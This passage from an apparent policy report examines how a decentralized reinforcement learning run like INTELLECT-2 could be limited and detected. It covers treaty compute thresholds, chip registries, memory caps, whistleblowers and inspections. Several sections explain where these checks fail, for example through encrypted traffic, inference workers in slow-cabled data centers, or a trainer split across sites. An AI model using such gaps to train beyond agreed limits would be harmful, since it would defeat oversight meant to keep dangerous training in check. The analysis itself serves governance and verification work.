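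An inspector might suspect reinforcement learning if computers generate many answers to the same question. INTELLECT-2's workers generated 16 for every question. But companies also generate many answers to the same question when they test a model, and some users do it to pick the best one.

The frequent weight updates are a better sign, because a chatbot's weights normally stay the same for weeks, while INTELLECT-2's changed about every 22 minutes. A worker that downloaded every version would have received about 4 terabytes a day, which an internet provider could easily notice. Miahi and Belilovsky's method of sending only the changed weights could cut this to around 40 gigabytes if it saved as much on a model of this size. Most internet traffic is also encrypted, so providers can see its volume and destination but not its content. Rahman rates monitoring by internet providers as having very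 low effectiveness against both private groups and states.

This similarity weakens one of the simplest proposals for monitoring known data centers. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, because training requires much faster connections than running a model. The chips could then serve existing models but not train new ones. Slow cables would block pretraining and the trainer's work in reinforcement learning, but inference workers don't need fast connections to one another, so a data center with slow cables could still generate rollouts for a trainer elsewhere.

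Inspectors could also ask the data center to declare its work, and then rerun some of it. That would show whether the chips ran the declared model on the declared questions. To find out what happened to the answers, inspectors would have to trace them to whoever received them.

A limit on reinforcement learning would be easiest to enforce at the trainer, which uses the generated text to update the weights. The trainer did about 18% of the computing in INTELLECT-2, if the reported ratio describes operations. A limit of 10^23 FLOP on the whole run would then correspond to about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP at the trainer. But the ratio varies from run to run, so lawmakers could not use the same conversion for every run.

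### A draft agreement that limits further training

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that sets such a limit. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. Member countries, led by the United States and China, would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

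A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, including all further training of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models are public, so governments can't realistically stop people from using them. But they think governments could still prevent large modifications.

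The draft's definition of training includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether generating rollouts counts. It probably does, because the definition also includes self-play, in which a model generates its own training material. If rollouts count, INTELLECT-2 would have been legal but would have required approval, based on the generous estimate of 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If only the trainer's 7 × 10^21 FLOP counted, Prime Intellect wouldn't have had to report the run to anyone.

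The approval process fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning. A developer would have to submit all its training data before starting, and American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would have to approve the run in writing. In reinforcement learning, the model generates most of the text it learns from, called rollouts, during the run. Inspectors could examine the base model, the tasks and the scoring program beforehand, but they would have to check the rollouts during training.

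Developers could also give an open model its first reasoning training within the limit, provided that the inspectors approved. For a base model like DeepSeek-V3, 10^23 FLOP is about 3% of the pretraining compute. In Ord's illustration, OpenAI's o1 needed only about 1% of pretraining compute to become a reasoning model.

Enforcing the limit would be difficult at this scale. Reinforcement learning with 10^23 FLOP takes about 94 H100s for 100 days if they run at 12.5% of their top speed. Renting them would cost around $650,000. Scher and colleagues say that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, so a run could exceed the limit on hardware that governments might struggle to find even if it were all in one building.

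To make up for this, the draft requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a registered facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition would cover a pool of strangers' computers. INTELLECT-2's contributors could each have kept a server with eight H100s at home, but connecting several of these servers to the run would have created an illegal cluster.

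This closes a gap in President Biden's revoked reporting rule, which covered only machines in a single building. But authorities would still have to discover that the machines were working together, and a contributor might not know how many others had joined.

Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. They cite an estimate that this amount falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below a single H100 within three years to offer the same protection. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

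The restricted topics include decentralized training methods that could help someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Miahi and Belilovsky's compression method might be restricted. Governments could prohibit researchers from publishing or teaching such work, even if they only wanted to make ordinary training cheaper. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan has downsides, including lost benefits from AI and new powers that authoritarian governments could abuse. They also say there is no political will for it yet.

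### Six ways to verify an agreement

Baker and colleagues examine how rival countries could check each other's compliance without exposing commercial or military secrets. They describe six methods, which they call layers, and argue that each could verify compliance by itself if states developed it fully. Using several would protect against the failure of any one. The last column of this table considers how each would work on a pool like INTELLECT-2's:

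| Layer | How it works | Use against a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a trustworthy record of their work | Could reach scattered machines, but many owners have older chips |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Suited to the trainer, since workers exchange little with one another |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Practical in data centers but not in thousands of homes |
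| Whistleblower programs | Insiders can report violations safely | Many people take part, but most know little about the whole run |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions in what staff tell them | Useful with the operator's employees |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Could identify the operator and link the sites |

The three methods that rely on people need the least preparation. The technical methods need much more research, and Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around them until that research is done. Security features in chips may also require owners to replace insecure hardware.

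Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They want inspectors to rule out large decentralized collections of chips as well as hidden data centers. A run like INTELLECT-2, which used a few dozen chips for two weeks, is far below that scale. They exclude small projects partly to protect privacy and avoid holding back innovation. A government that wanted to catch such runs would have to accept less privacy and less innovation.

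### Controlling base models, trainers and servers

The earliest opportunity to limit decentralized reinforcement learning is when a company decides whether to release a base model's weights. If it keeps them private, outsiders can't train the model further on any hardware. The best-documented alternative is for a pool of computers to pretrain its own base model, but the result is much weaker. Covenant-72B, which was trained this way, was only about as good as a model that Meta released in 2023.

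Withholding weights has no effect on models that are already public. It also seriously hampers people who are not involved in decentralized training, such as researchers who study open models and small companies that adapt them. It would increase the concentration of power that Kryś and colleagues hope decentralization will reduce. Companies can choose to keep their weights private, and the European and Californian laws impose duties on developers of the most compute-intensive models without banning the models' release.

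The trainer is a more precise target. An authority that locates it can stop the run, examine the tasks and count the accepted rollouts, with almost no effect on other people. Ordinary legal powers already apply to a company that operates a trainer openly. But no law now in force requires anyone to register a trainer because of its size. INTELLECT-2's trainer may have been a single eight-chip server, and even the draft treaty wouldn't cover such a server on its own.

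Larger models take more memory to train, so their trainers are harder to keep small. Rahman proposes limiting unregistered clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The published draft of the treaty already includes a memory limit. Rahman calculates that a site at his proposed limit could train a model with about 91 billion parameters. A trainer for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need more than seven times as much memory.

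An inference worker only has to hold the weights, which for the same model take up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, about half the limit. The memory rule would therefore require registration of the trainers for the largest models but not of most workers. Rahman rates the rule's burden on bystanders as low, since ordinary research computers and gaming machines have far less memory than the limit. Dividing the trainer among several sites, as Miahi and Belilovsky did with a small model, would make the rule less effective, though the treaty's definition would still count the connected sites as one cluster.

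An authority that couldn't find the trainer could still use the coordination servers, which in a run like INTELLECT-2 record the workers' addresses and control who can join. A court could order the companies that host such servers to block new contributors and identify existing ones. Contributors would lose some privacy, and other customers could lose service if the authorities seized shared machines. Authorities would lose this option if developers achieved the peer-to-peer coordination they are aiming for.

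### Chip sales and registries

Rahman rates several countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden people who aren't doing any distributed training:

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
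| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

His ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and they apply to a wealthy developer that pretrains a model on its own hardware. Some of them would change for reinforcement learning on other people's machines.

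A chip registry would record who owns each chip and when it changes hands. It is attractive because it doesn't depend on where the chips are or how their owners connect them. Scattered pretraining also needs more chips than pretraining in a single cluster, which makes it harder to keep them all out of a registry.

Location checks would make the registry more reliable. Servers in known places would send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. According to Rahman, current chips can't do this, and owners can't add the feature later unless the chips already have suitable firmware. Scher and colleagues expect mechanisms that can resist a capable government to take another two to five years to develop.

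The owners of chips in a training pool may have bought and registered them legally. A chip registry would show that someone in Ohio owns eight H100s, but not that the person lends them to a training run. The registry would be most useful after an authority had found the run by other means and wanted to know who else might be involved.

Gaming cards are another difficulty because they can replace data-center chips as inference workers, as in Echo-2. A registry that also covered them would be far larger, and Rahman's rating of the burden as low would no longer be plausible. Scher and colleagues ask governments for less than this, only reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent.

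The United States restricts exports of AI chips to dozens of countries, which limits how much hardware people there can contribute to decentralized training. The restrictions don't affect chips that people in other countries already own.

### Whistleblowers and inspections

Training spread across many sites involves more people than training in one place, and any of them could report it. Rahman points out that a developer with hundreds of sites needs staff to buy, install and repair the machines. He expects whistleblower programs to work well against private groups but poorly against states, because insiders in another country may be hard to reach or protect.

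Rahman proposes rewards for reporting unauthorized training, modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. His program would run parallel to the one in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. According to Rahman, the Senate had passed the bill by spring 2026. To become law, it would also need the approval of the House of Representatives and normally the president's signature.

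A training run on volunteers' computers has fewer employees who could report it, since contributors look after their own machines. The contributors may see only a stream of maths problems, and may support the project too strongly to report it. But officials hardly need a whistleblower when a run is public and anyone can join without permission. Prime Intellect announced INTELLECT-2 publicly and showed its progress on a website. An official could have joined as a worker, downloaded the weights and seen which tasks the model was learning from.

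An operator who wanted to keep a run secret would have to recruit contributors privately and would probably find far fewer. This is a strong reason to doubt that a very large run could be both secret and open to strangers. Secrecy is easier for a single developer that owns all its sites, the case Rahman studied, but that developer has to pay for all the hardware.

Short-notice inspections could confirm a suspicion. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The American and Chinese governments would both have to approve each visit, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. No such arrangement exists for AI, but Rahman notes that the United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections a year under their nuclear arms treaty from 2011 to 2022.

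Twenty visits a year are enough to check suspicious data centers but not hundreds of private addresses. Inspecting homes would also intrude on people who only lent out a graphics card. Rahman says that evidence from a single site can expose a whole operation, but that asynchronous training can continue after losing some machines. He therefore recommends inspecting the suspected sites together. For a run like INTELLECT-2, inspectors would learn most by visiting the operator first, because its servers hold the list of workers.
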